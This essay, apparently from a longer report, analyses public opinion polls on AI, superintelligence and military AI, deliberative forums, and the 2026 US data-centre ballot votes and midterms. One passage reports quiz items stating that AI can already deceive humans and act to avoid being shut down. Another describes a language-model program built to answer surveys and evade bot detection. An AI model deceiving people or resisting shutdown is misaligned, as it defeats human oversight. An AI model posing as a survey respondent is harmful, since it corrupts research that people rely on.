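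The same people agreed very strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with agreement averaging about 6.1 out of 7 in both Britain and the United States. Yet Americans, on average, rated a machine that would make such decisions as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. Calling it a "defence system" may have raised its rating, and the average excluded some people who agreed with the principle but said they couldn't assess the weapon. Still, the many Americans who tell pollsters that AI must stay under human control might be less firm about it if their government offered a particular system as protection.

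Among the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues examined, believing that AI benefits society was most strongly associated with support for military AI. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force.

The researchers had predicted that people who saw AI as risky would oppose its military use, but support was 0.10 points higher for each extra point of perceived risk. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is dangerous also expect rival states to have it, and conclude that their own army needs it. If so, warnings about superintelligence could persuade some voters that their own government should build it first.

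Another possible explanation is acquiescence, or a habit of giving high numbers, which could raise a person's scores for both risk and support. It might also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were keener on military AI, a result that was also contrary to prediction. The survey took place at a single point in time and can't distinguish between these explanations.

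Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was among people in the same country. A national average is therefore a poor guide to what any one person thinks, even where two countries' averages clearly differ. Differences in how many people were hopeful about AI, or ready to use force, accounted for about half of the variation between countries. The nine countries do not include Russia, India, Israel or Ukraine, where recent wars or rivalries might have produced different answers.

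### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, but not China. Its surveys outside the United States reached 28,333 adults in nationally representative samples, so it is a better guide to whole populations than the two online surveys. However, its questions were simpler. Respondents said whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively.

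Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports medians across 25 countries, meaning the figure for the middle country when all 25 are ranked. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Median distrust was 48% for the United States and 60% for China. The European Union's lead doesn't depend on its own citizens, since median trust in it was 48% in countries outside it and 54% in the nine member states surveyed.

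The European Union is better known for regulating AI than for building it, and people might trust it less if it had its own superintelligence. The figures for the United States and China matter more here. If either country controlled a superintelligence, most people elsewhere would be living with a power they don't trust even to regulate AI, and they would have no say in an American vote or a Chinese decision about it.

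Americans are unusually distrustful of their own government on AI regulation. The Ukrainian technology news site dev.ua, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against an average of 54%. A Pew survey described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) similarly found that 67% of American adults distrusted the government to regulate AI.

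People in other countries may therefore be less likely than Americans to want AI regulated but distrust the government to do it. Where most people trust the government with AI, a state-run project might face less resistance than in the United States, but this is a guess, because Pew asked only about regulation. Dreksler and colleagues reviewed mainly American and British research, and they warn against applying their findings to other parts of the world, partly because people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI.

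### How far to trust the Chinese results

Taken at face value, the surveys suggest that the Chinese public likes AI and wants the state in charge of it. In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents saw AI as an opportunity more than those in any other country. They also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7, against 5.40 in the United States and 4.77 in India. Their agreement reflects less caution than it may seem to, because regulation in the experiment could be meant to promote innovation, and Chinese respondents liked such rules almost as much as safety rules.

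They also rated every kind of proposal higher than people in other countries did, which Lundgren and Tallberg put down to different habits in using rating scales. A forced choice avoids this problem, but the military survey didn't use one. Average support in that survey was highest in China, at 5.39, and lowest in Britain, at 4.61.

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether such averages are comparable. This requires that two people with the same underlying attitude give the same score whichever country they live in, a property called scalar invariance. Ratings of the six uses passed this test only when the researchers treated lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate scales. The country ranking based on all six uses together is therefore unreliable, but the finding that support was lower for lethal uses in every country still holds. Willingness to answer also differed between countries. Of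 the 1,000 respondents in each country, 827 in China rated all six uses, compared with 567 in France.

Online panels miss people who are rarely or never online, and in China and India many of these people are poor, old or rural. In the seven-country experiment, 46% of the Chinese sample and 58% of the Indian sample had a high level of education. The weighting corrected for education, age and gender, but not for where people lived.

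The gap between safety and innovation was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these. A panel that recruits too many prosperous people will therefore probably understate how much the country prefers safety. However, some of the 8.5 points may reflect nationality, because people with high incomes and degrees were most common in the Indian and Chinese samples.

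Translation can also affect answers. Professional translators worked on both surveys, and a second team of linguists checked the military survey, but some words have no exact equivalent. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a phrase about protecting people from AI may also make respondents think of national security. This probably doesn't explain the weak Chinese preference for safety, since the German word *Sicherheit* has the same double meaning and Germans preferred safety by 21 points.

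The hardest problem is that Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they said. Someone who doubts that a survey is confidential has good reason not to say that technology firms would regulate AI better than the authorities. A conjoint experiment offers some protection, because a respondent who picks a proposal for one feature could appear to have picked it for another. With only three features shown, that protection is limited. Caution could therefore have inflated the Chinese preference for government and for national rules. It is less likely to have affected the choice between safety and innovation, since the Chinese state promotes both and neither answer looks disloyal.

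Average support for military AI in Taiwan was 5.30, almost the same as in China. Taiwan is a democracy where people can criticise their government freely, so it is harder to attribute all of the support in China to respondents' caution about criticising theirs. However, the threat from China gives people in Taiwan a reason of their own to support military AI.

A list experiment would help to measure the effect of respondents' caution. Researchers would show half of a Chinese sample four harmless statements, and the other half the same four plus a fifth, perhaps that no government should build an AI that nobody can control. Respondents would report only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody would have to admit agreeing with the fifth. If the second group's average count were 0.4 higher, about 40% of people would agree with the fifth statement.

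## Whether people hold settled opinions about superintelligence

A list experiment can uncover a hidden opinion, but it doesn't help if the person had no opinion until the interviewer asked. That could easily happen with superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and few voters have had to decide anything about it. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey had just read a description of it when they answered. If many of them made up their answers on the spot, a referendum campaign might overturn the survey's 64% majority within weeks.

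### Two theories of survey answers

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but the 1956 answers predicted both about equally well. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random, giving what political scientists call nonattitudes.

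A poll's total can stay steady even when many people change their answers. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether anyone should build superintelligence. Only 400 have a real opinion, and 300 of those are against. The other 600 answer at random, so about 300 of them also say they are against, and the pollster reports 60% against. When the same people answer again a month later, the total is still about 60%, although roughly 300 of those who answered at random have changed sides.

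The guessing also makes the majority look smaller than it is among people with real opinions, 75% of whom are against, because random answers to a two-way question pull the result towards an even split. Guessing can't produce a large majority unless something, such as a tendency to agree with survey statements or slanted wording, pushes the guessers in one direction.

John Zaller gave a different account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people pick up reasons on both sides of an issue from the news and from conversation. They reject some that conflict with their values, if they know enough to notice the conflict, and they answer a poll based on whichever reasons come to mind. Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, might sincerely oppose superintelligence the day after reading about the Hugging Face breach and just as sincerely support it the day after reading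 about a new dementia drug.

Converse's theory predicts that many people asked about superintelligence will say they don't know if the pollster lets them, and that individuals will switch sides without any pattern. Zaller's theory predicts that people will accept reasons on both sides and that their answers will follow what they have just read or heard. It also predicts that a campaign will often shift people with a moderate interest in politics the most, because those who follow politics closely hear most of the arguments but can answer many of them, and those who ignore politics hear very little.

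Individual answers can also change because the question is vague. Christopher Achen argued against Converse in 1975 that people with stable views will give unstable answers if they have to guess what a question means. His objection applies strongly to superintelligence, which a respondent might take to mean a better chatbot one month and a machine beyond human control the next.

### Missing and mixed opinions

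The share of people without an opinion depends a good deal on the answers a survey offers. When Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans about high-level machine intelligence in 2018, 42% neither supported nor opposed it. In the Future of Life Institute survey, the three groups reported for superhuman AI add up to 96%, so only about 4% gave no position, although some of the 16% with ambiguous views may also have been undecided. The fall from 42% to 4% is weak evidence that seven years of news about AI gave people opinions, because the two surveys offered such different answers.

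A Swiss survey from 2025 suggests that people have vaguer opinions about who should control AI than about AI itself. For *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the EPFL AI Center in Lausanne wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 people replied. About 98% said how they felt about AI's effect on society, though 30% were neutral. When asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 27% didn't know, the second most common answer after the Swiss government at 31%. The true share who don't know is probably higher, because people who felt they knew nothing about AI may have ignored the letter.

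A third of Annenberg's American respondents were similarly unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. If opinions about control are this unsettled, a campaign about a particular centralised project could probably change more minds than one about whether to be careful.

There is better evidence for Zaller's prediction that people hold reasons on both sides. At least a third of the institute's respondents saw good reasons both for and against building superhuman AI. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2023 poll in which 46% of Americans thought AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. In a Quinnipiac poll from April 2025, cited by the Future of Life Institute, 44% expected more harm and 38% more good, which leaves at most 18% in between. Some people may have made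 up their minds in those two years, but many probably chose one answer despite having mixed feelings.

Public opinion on some questions has been steady for years. Dreksler and colleagues report that 73% of Americans in 2023 thought machines that could think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same as in 2015. But over the same years, the share who thought AI could eventually threaten human existence rose from 44% to 55%, according to AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety*.

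These totals can't show whether individuals kept the same opinion. Even among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, the 3.4-point rise in support for more regulation could mean that about 3% changed their minds, or that 20% started supporting it and almost 17% stopped.

Even aggregate poll results on superintelligence are scarce. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which groups similar questions from a collection of 1,785, has five on banning superintelligence, all from one organisation and from only two points in time. A proper test of Converse's theory would require asking the same people the same question several times, as he did in his interviews.

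### Knowledge and worry

The Future of Life Institute survey suggests that people who know more about AI are more opposed to superintelligence, the opposite of what we would expect if opposition came from ignorance. The survey measured knowledge by asking respondents whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would have it within some number of years, or would never have it. High scorers got 12 or more right, and low scorers got seven or fewer.

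| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Never build superhuman AI, or not until proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Content with development under current conditions | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Abundance is a good reason to build it | 71% | 67% | 54% |

High scorers were more worried, but they were also keener on some of the benefits. Low scorers were less likely than high scorers to call a reason good, and this held for almost every reason, for or against. Some low scorers may have had weaker opinions. Others may not have been reading the questions, since someone who clicked through the quiz without looking would probably have got a low score and then given equally meaningless opinions.

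The pattern changes when respondents rate their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Support was 39% among both low scorers and people who used AI tools every day. Scores were largely unrelated to how often people used AI, and the largest group of high scorers said they had only a basic understanding of it.

Neither the quiz scores nor the responses of self-rated experts show what would happen if the public learned more. An opponent of superintelligence could still quote the quiz scores as evidence that informed people share their worries, and a supporter could quote the self-rated experts as evidence that familiarity makes people more relaxed.

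The quiz partly measures worry, because people who already feared AI were more likely to guess the right answers to two of its 16 questions. Those answers were that AI can already deceive humans and that it can act to avoid being shut down. Just under half of respondents got the deception question right, and fewer got the shutdown question right. Someone who got ten of the other 14 questions right would score 12, a high score, if they suspected AI of both behaviours, and ten, a moderate score, if they suspected it of neither. Both claims may well be true, and learning them could also make someone more worried.

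The high and low scorers also differed in age and education. Among high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college, while 36% of low scorers were under 35 and 78% had no college education. People who rated their own knowledge highly were more often young men. Some people may also use chatbots every day because they already like AI. To find out how learning about AI affects opinions, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare it with the rest.

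### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small study of people who heard arguments about superintelligence. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

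Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

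Newcomers changed their views most. This is consistent with Zaller, who expected inattentive people to be hard to reach because they usually miss the message. In a lecture hall, everyone hears it. In a national campaign, many people like these newcomers would never hear the argument.

The study is weak evidence about voters in general. The audience had chosen to come to a talk about AI killing everyone, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares asked their questions straight after the event, so the rise might have disappeared within a week. They also asked how likely disaster was, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

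### Asking people again after they have deliberated

Organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample, then give some respondents balanced briefing materials and bring them together in small groups to discuss the issue and question experts with opposing views. Everyone then answers the same questions again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussions, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. A citizens' assembly also starts with random selection, but its members usually meet for longer and write recommendations.

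qfrerichs (2019), in *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a deliberative poll on AGI because the public knew so little about it. Since then, organisers have held several deliberations on AI, but none of those below asked participants to choose whether to build superintelligence.

The largest took place over a weekend in October 2023, when Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed 38 proposals about chatbots, including whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. The share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. It rose by similar amounts in Germany and Brazil, and by 8.8 points in Spain, to 74.6%. These figures don't subtract any change in the control group of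 1,108 people.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) say in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the results apply to each country's general population. That seems too confident, because the participants came from YouGov's opt-in panels and only about 9% of the people in the first survey went on to take part, probably those with more interest in AI than most. The share of American participants who had used a chatbot also rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, so some may have warmed to AI after trying one, whatever they thought of the arguments.

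Stanford's later forums had narrower subjects. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare. The law doesn't deal with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each action. Similarly, some Americans would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe. The announcement doesn't give figures for how much opinions changed.

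The Swiss researchers chose 40 volunteers from their survey for a citizens' assembly, which met for four days in November 2025. Members drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and labels for human-made work. They didn't want AI making decisions for them and called for limits on how far AI systems can act alone. In a questionnaire at the end, they reported a more favourable view of AI, on average, than before.

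It is hard to tell how much of that came from the organisers. The EPFL AI Center ran the assembly, and the main expert speaker came from there. One proposal called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL as an example. But members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and a group meeting at a university might well want to fund universities anyway.

People became more favourable to AI after discussing chatbots and AI policy, and more worried after an evening about extinction. Learning about AI doesn't seem to push opinion in one direction, and what people hear probably matters more than how much. The organisers of an assembly on superintelligence would therefore have to choose speakers very carefully, especially since experts are so divided over the danger. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, argues that assemblies are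 well suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept. That would be a large part of any decision to build superintelligence.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are bigger, but participants answer questions online and vote on one another's statements, so the results don't measure opinion before and after a briefing. In the eighth round, described in *Built on Shared Knowledge*, 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth from AI. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. The project says that this isn't a representative opinion poll.

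Even so, one pair of answers illustrates what Zaller described. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose direct cash payments to people and 9% chose grants to governments or better public services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to run them. If so, the fund question made people think of corruption, while the community question didn't. A campaign for a state-run superintelligence would face the same distrust once its opponents mentioned who would be in charge.

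Siddarth (2025), who heads the project, says in *AI + Democracy* that public input, including from these exercises, does little to constrain powerful organisations because the people giving it have no leverage. A company can hold a forum on how its chatbot should behave and still build superintelligence without asking anyone.

### Careless and fake respondents

Some poll answers don't reflect anyone's opinion. Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data* reports an earlier Pew study in which 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in samples gave false or illogical answers. Such answers can greatly distort results for unusual opinions. In December 2023, a poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls that result almost certainly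 wrong. When Pew asked its own probability panel the same question, only 3% of people under 30 agreed, according to WPXI.

Careless answers are much less likely to create a false majority. If 7% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents had given meaningless answers, the 64% would be between 61% and 69% among the rest, depending on what the careless respondents had picked. But careless respondents could account for all of the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The people content with superhuman AI were also unusually young, and Pew Research Center finds that opt-in polls can be unreliable for measuring young adults' attitudes.

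NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) cites much higher estimates of fraud in commercial research, from 15% to 30%. At 30%, the institute's majority would disappear only if nearly every fake respondent had chosen the cautious answers.

Random clicking would be unlikely to produce such one-sided answers, but a language model might. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program he built to take surveys on its own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, its answers looked human and it evaded the usual detection methods. Thousands of copies of one model could all lean the same way on superintelligence, and a pollster wouldn't know which way. Asking people not to use AI may not help much, since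 explicit instructions had less effect than other features of a survey in the experiments described in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026).

Westwood showed that a program can fool a survey, but not how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and others overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and they posted it online. One of them works for Prolific, which would lose business if researchers stopped trusting online samples, and another used to advise it. But NORC and Pew run panels that compete with such samples, so they have an interest too. Many apparent bots have turned out to be people abroad who fill in surveys for money.

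Pew Research Center (2026) says that panels recruited offline by random sampling are "generally immune" to bogus respondents. A member of Pew's panel could still ask a chatbot for the answers, but each member has a single account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average. Pew calculates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in sites could make $30,000 a month by taking 200 surveys a day on each account at a dollar a survey.

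The cautious majorities shrink only a little in probability samples, which suggests that fake respondents aren't producing them. In AP-NORC's probability panel, 64% said AI is developing too fast, compared with 71% in YouGov's opt-in poll in May 2026, and differences in wording could explain a gap of that size. In the EPFL AI Center's survey of random addresses, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly and 12% disagreed. The Future of Life Institute's American survey had very similar figures for heavy regulation, at 73% and 12%.

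AP-NORC asked about AI in general, so its result supports the polls on pace but can't confirm the institute's 64% on superintelligence. A pollster with a probability panel could check that figure by repeating the institute's question without the briefing and asking the same people again a few months later. If most of them gave the same answer both times, it would be much harder to dismiss the 64% as nonattitudes.

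## How Americans voted on AI in 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and they favoured limits in 40. Data centres house the computer servers on which companies train and run AI models. A town that turns one down may lose jobs and tax revenue, so these votes had consequences that poll answers don't. However, none of the measures concerned superintelligence, and people can object to a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI.

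### The ballot measures

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or supported development. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) sorted the measures by type for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections.

| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
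| Ban all data centres | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Passed |
| Ban some data centres, such as large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Require voters to approve certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
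| Advise against data centres (non-binding) | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advise in favour of data centres (non-binding) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezone land or allow data centres on it | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Require a review of certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Only five of the 41 were full bans. Many of the others allowed smaller data centres, or large ones that met certain conditions. According to the National Law Review, the most common approach was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, roughly what 20,000 American homes use on average. That cap allows what most people think of as an ordinary data centre but excludes the giant campuses that companies are building for AI. Critics say the number has no clear technical basis and relies on old data about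 facility sizes.

A measure in Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day. A measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, requires voter approval for a proposed data centre on a former car factory site if it costs more than $450 million.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and certain other industrial projects. Some people may have voted against it for reasons unrelated to data centres.

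Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year. The first was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where residents voted by 66% to 34% (2,710 to 1,371) to require a public vote on large tax-incentive districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) reports that they were responding to unwanted construction. In June, early results in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, pointed to an easy win for California's first permanent ban on data centres (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data centres and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on prohibiting them.

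The 40 wins out of 41 overstate how much separate evidence there is. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and its four rezoning measures were all in the city of Wilmington and appear to have concerned a single $6 billion project. Another nine measures were non-binding. Counting wins also treats narrow results and landslides alike.

### What the exit polls found

Exit polls ask people how and why they voted, as they leave a polling place or, for early voters, in the weeks before election day. In NBC's exit poll, 23% said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Seventy-six per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

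The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the combined 56% as covering "AI and data centers". If the question mentioned both, the 56% would include people worried about electricity bills and people worried about human extinction, with no way to tell them apart.

People could call several issues crucial, so Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes too far in taking the result to show that data centres were a top issue for most voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed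 by the Associated Press named the economy or democracy as the country's top issue, and that the cost of living and government corruption weighed heavily on many of them.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes in its post-election poll, at 1% (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This is probably so far below NBC's 56% because NBC's respondents could call any number of issues crucial or major, while Cygnal's seem to have named only the one that mattered most. Ruth, the invented nurse from Ohio, chose her candidate for Congress because of hospital closures. She could truthfully tell NBC that data centres were a major factor and tell Cygnal that healthcare decided her vote.

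Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But apparently few voters in 2026 chose a candidate because they wanted the government to act against an industry.

Two-thirds of voters also expected AI to do more harm than good to society, according to NBC's exit poll, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The agreement between broadcasters on data centres may be weaker evidence than it looks, because they often share a survey. According to a 2025 note from CBS News, the research company SSRS polled voters for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC together. If CBS and NBC shared a poll again in 2026, their similar results are a single piece of evidence.

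### Candidates and campaign money

Several candidates who campaigned on data centres or AI won important races. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to halt data centre construction, was elected governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after attacking his opponent's support for the industry. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the broadest state laws on AI, won seats in the House of Representatives.

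Their campaigns mostly focused on more immediate concerns than superintelligence. In Pennsylvania, Paige Cognetti's advertisement about data centres referred to earlier companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up" (Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*). She also won (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In Georgia, however, Senator Jon Ossoff said in his victory speech that technology bosses were building bunkers while warning that AI risked causing human extinction.

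The AI industry funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

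NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million for all AI super PACs, which is less than those two figures combined, and takes it from a tracker that covers House and Senate seats.

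The networks' win rates, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation, because Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of campaign-finance records. That analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), reports that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

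Leading the Future lost most of the races in which it took risks. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But most Republicans backed by the pro-safeguard side also lost close races, so being a Republican in 2026 may have hurt candidates more than any link to AI money.

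The most expensive contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters therefore had no clear choice between more regulation and less, so the result doesn't show that they rejected AI regulation.

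A super PAC's support is also a poor guide to what a candidate thinks. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed.

### Why a win doesn't show that AI caused it

Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats in 2026 and increased their numbers in 33 states, according to Bonatesta. Many of those states had no local vote on data centres in November. Given these broad gains, most of the winning candidates who opposed data centres might have won anyway.

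Voters had strong reasons besides AI to turn against the governing party. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump and reports that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. In the AP survey, about four in ten said they used their vote for Congress to express opposition to him. CNN's *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) found Democratic voters united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. The exit polls give little support to the view of an investment analyst, quoted by The Free Press Journal, that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

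In the Ohio Senate exit poll, people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown (CBS News, 2026), but this doesn't show that the issue won him votes. Suppose three-quarters of Ohio's voters opposed one, as in the country as a whole, and the issue changed nobody's vote. If Brown won 52% overall, he would also win about 52% of the people who opposed data centres, and CBS could have reported the same result.

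Surveys can partly correct for this. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, so it doesn't just reflect Democrats disliking data centres. That makes it better evidence than the Ohio result. But the survey asked about data centres and voting plans at the same time, so some people may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

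CBS found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area, yet they voted predominantly for Republicans. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the issue could still have shifted a few per cent of them, enough to decide a close race.

In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits, which Hinojosa called a halt "in name only". Abbott still lost to Hinojosa. Either voters cared more about other issues or they didn't believe him, but the result doesn't show which.

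Groups that campaign on data centres credit the issue for the Democrats' victory. Climate Power, the clean-energy campaign, said a Hart Research exit poll showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026)). But a party can have a big advantage on an issue that changes few votes. To estimate the effect, researchers could compare towns where a company had proposed a data centre with similar towns where nobody had. If the issue changed votes, Democrats should have gained more between 2024 and 2026 in the towns with proposals.

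### Power bills or AI

The local measures don't have this problem, because people voted directly on data centres, but it is unclear whether they were judging the buildings or the AI inside them.

The content of the measures suggests that they were aimed at data centres rather than at AI itself. They limit electricity, water, land and tax incentives, and the National Law Review links the 25-megawatt caps to worries about the grid and household bills. None of the types of measure in Ballotpedia's list depends on what the computers are used for. For example, a 25-megawatt cap would allow a small data centre that trains AI but block a large one that streams films.

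People also tend to give local reasons for opposing data centres. In the August survey, 65% opposed them in their communities. When the researchers asked respondents to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. These are the reasons that came to mind first, though. Someone who mentions noise might put up with it for a hospital or a car factory, so noise may not be their whole objection.

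The places that voted weren't typical either. Data centres usually reached the ballot because somebody had proposed one nearby and residents had organised against it, although some councils called a vote themselves. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected only about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so the tally doesn't include Joplin. In Independence, also in Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives weren't subject to a referendum. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a statewide vote on a 25-megawatt limit. That vote would have been more informative, because most voters would have lived far from any proposed site. The proposal needed 413,487 signatures and didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot.

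Selection can't fully explain the results, because opposition is also high in places without a campaign. If 76% of voters across the country would oppose a local data centre, restrictions would probably pass in most towns that voted on them.

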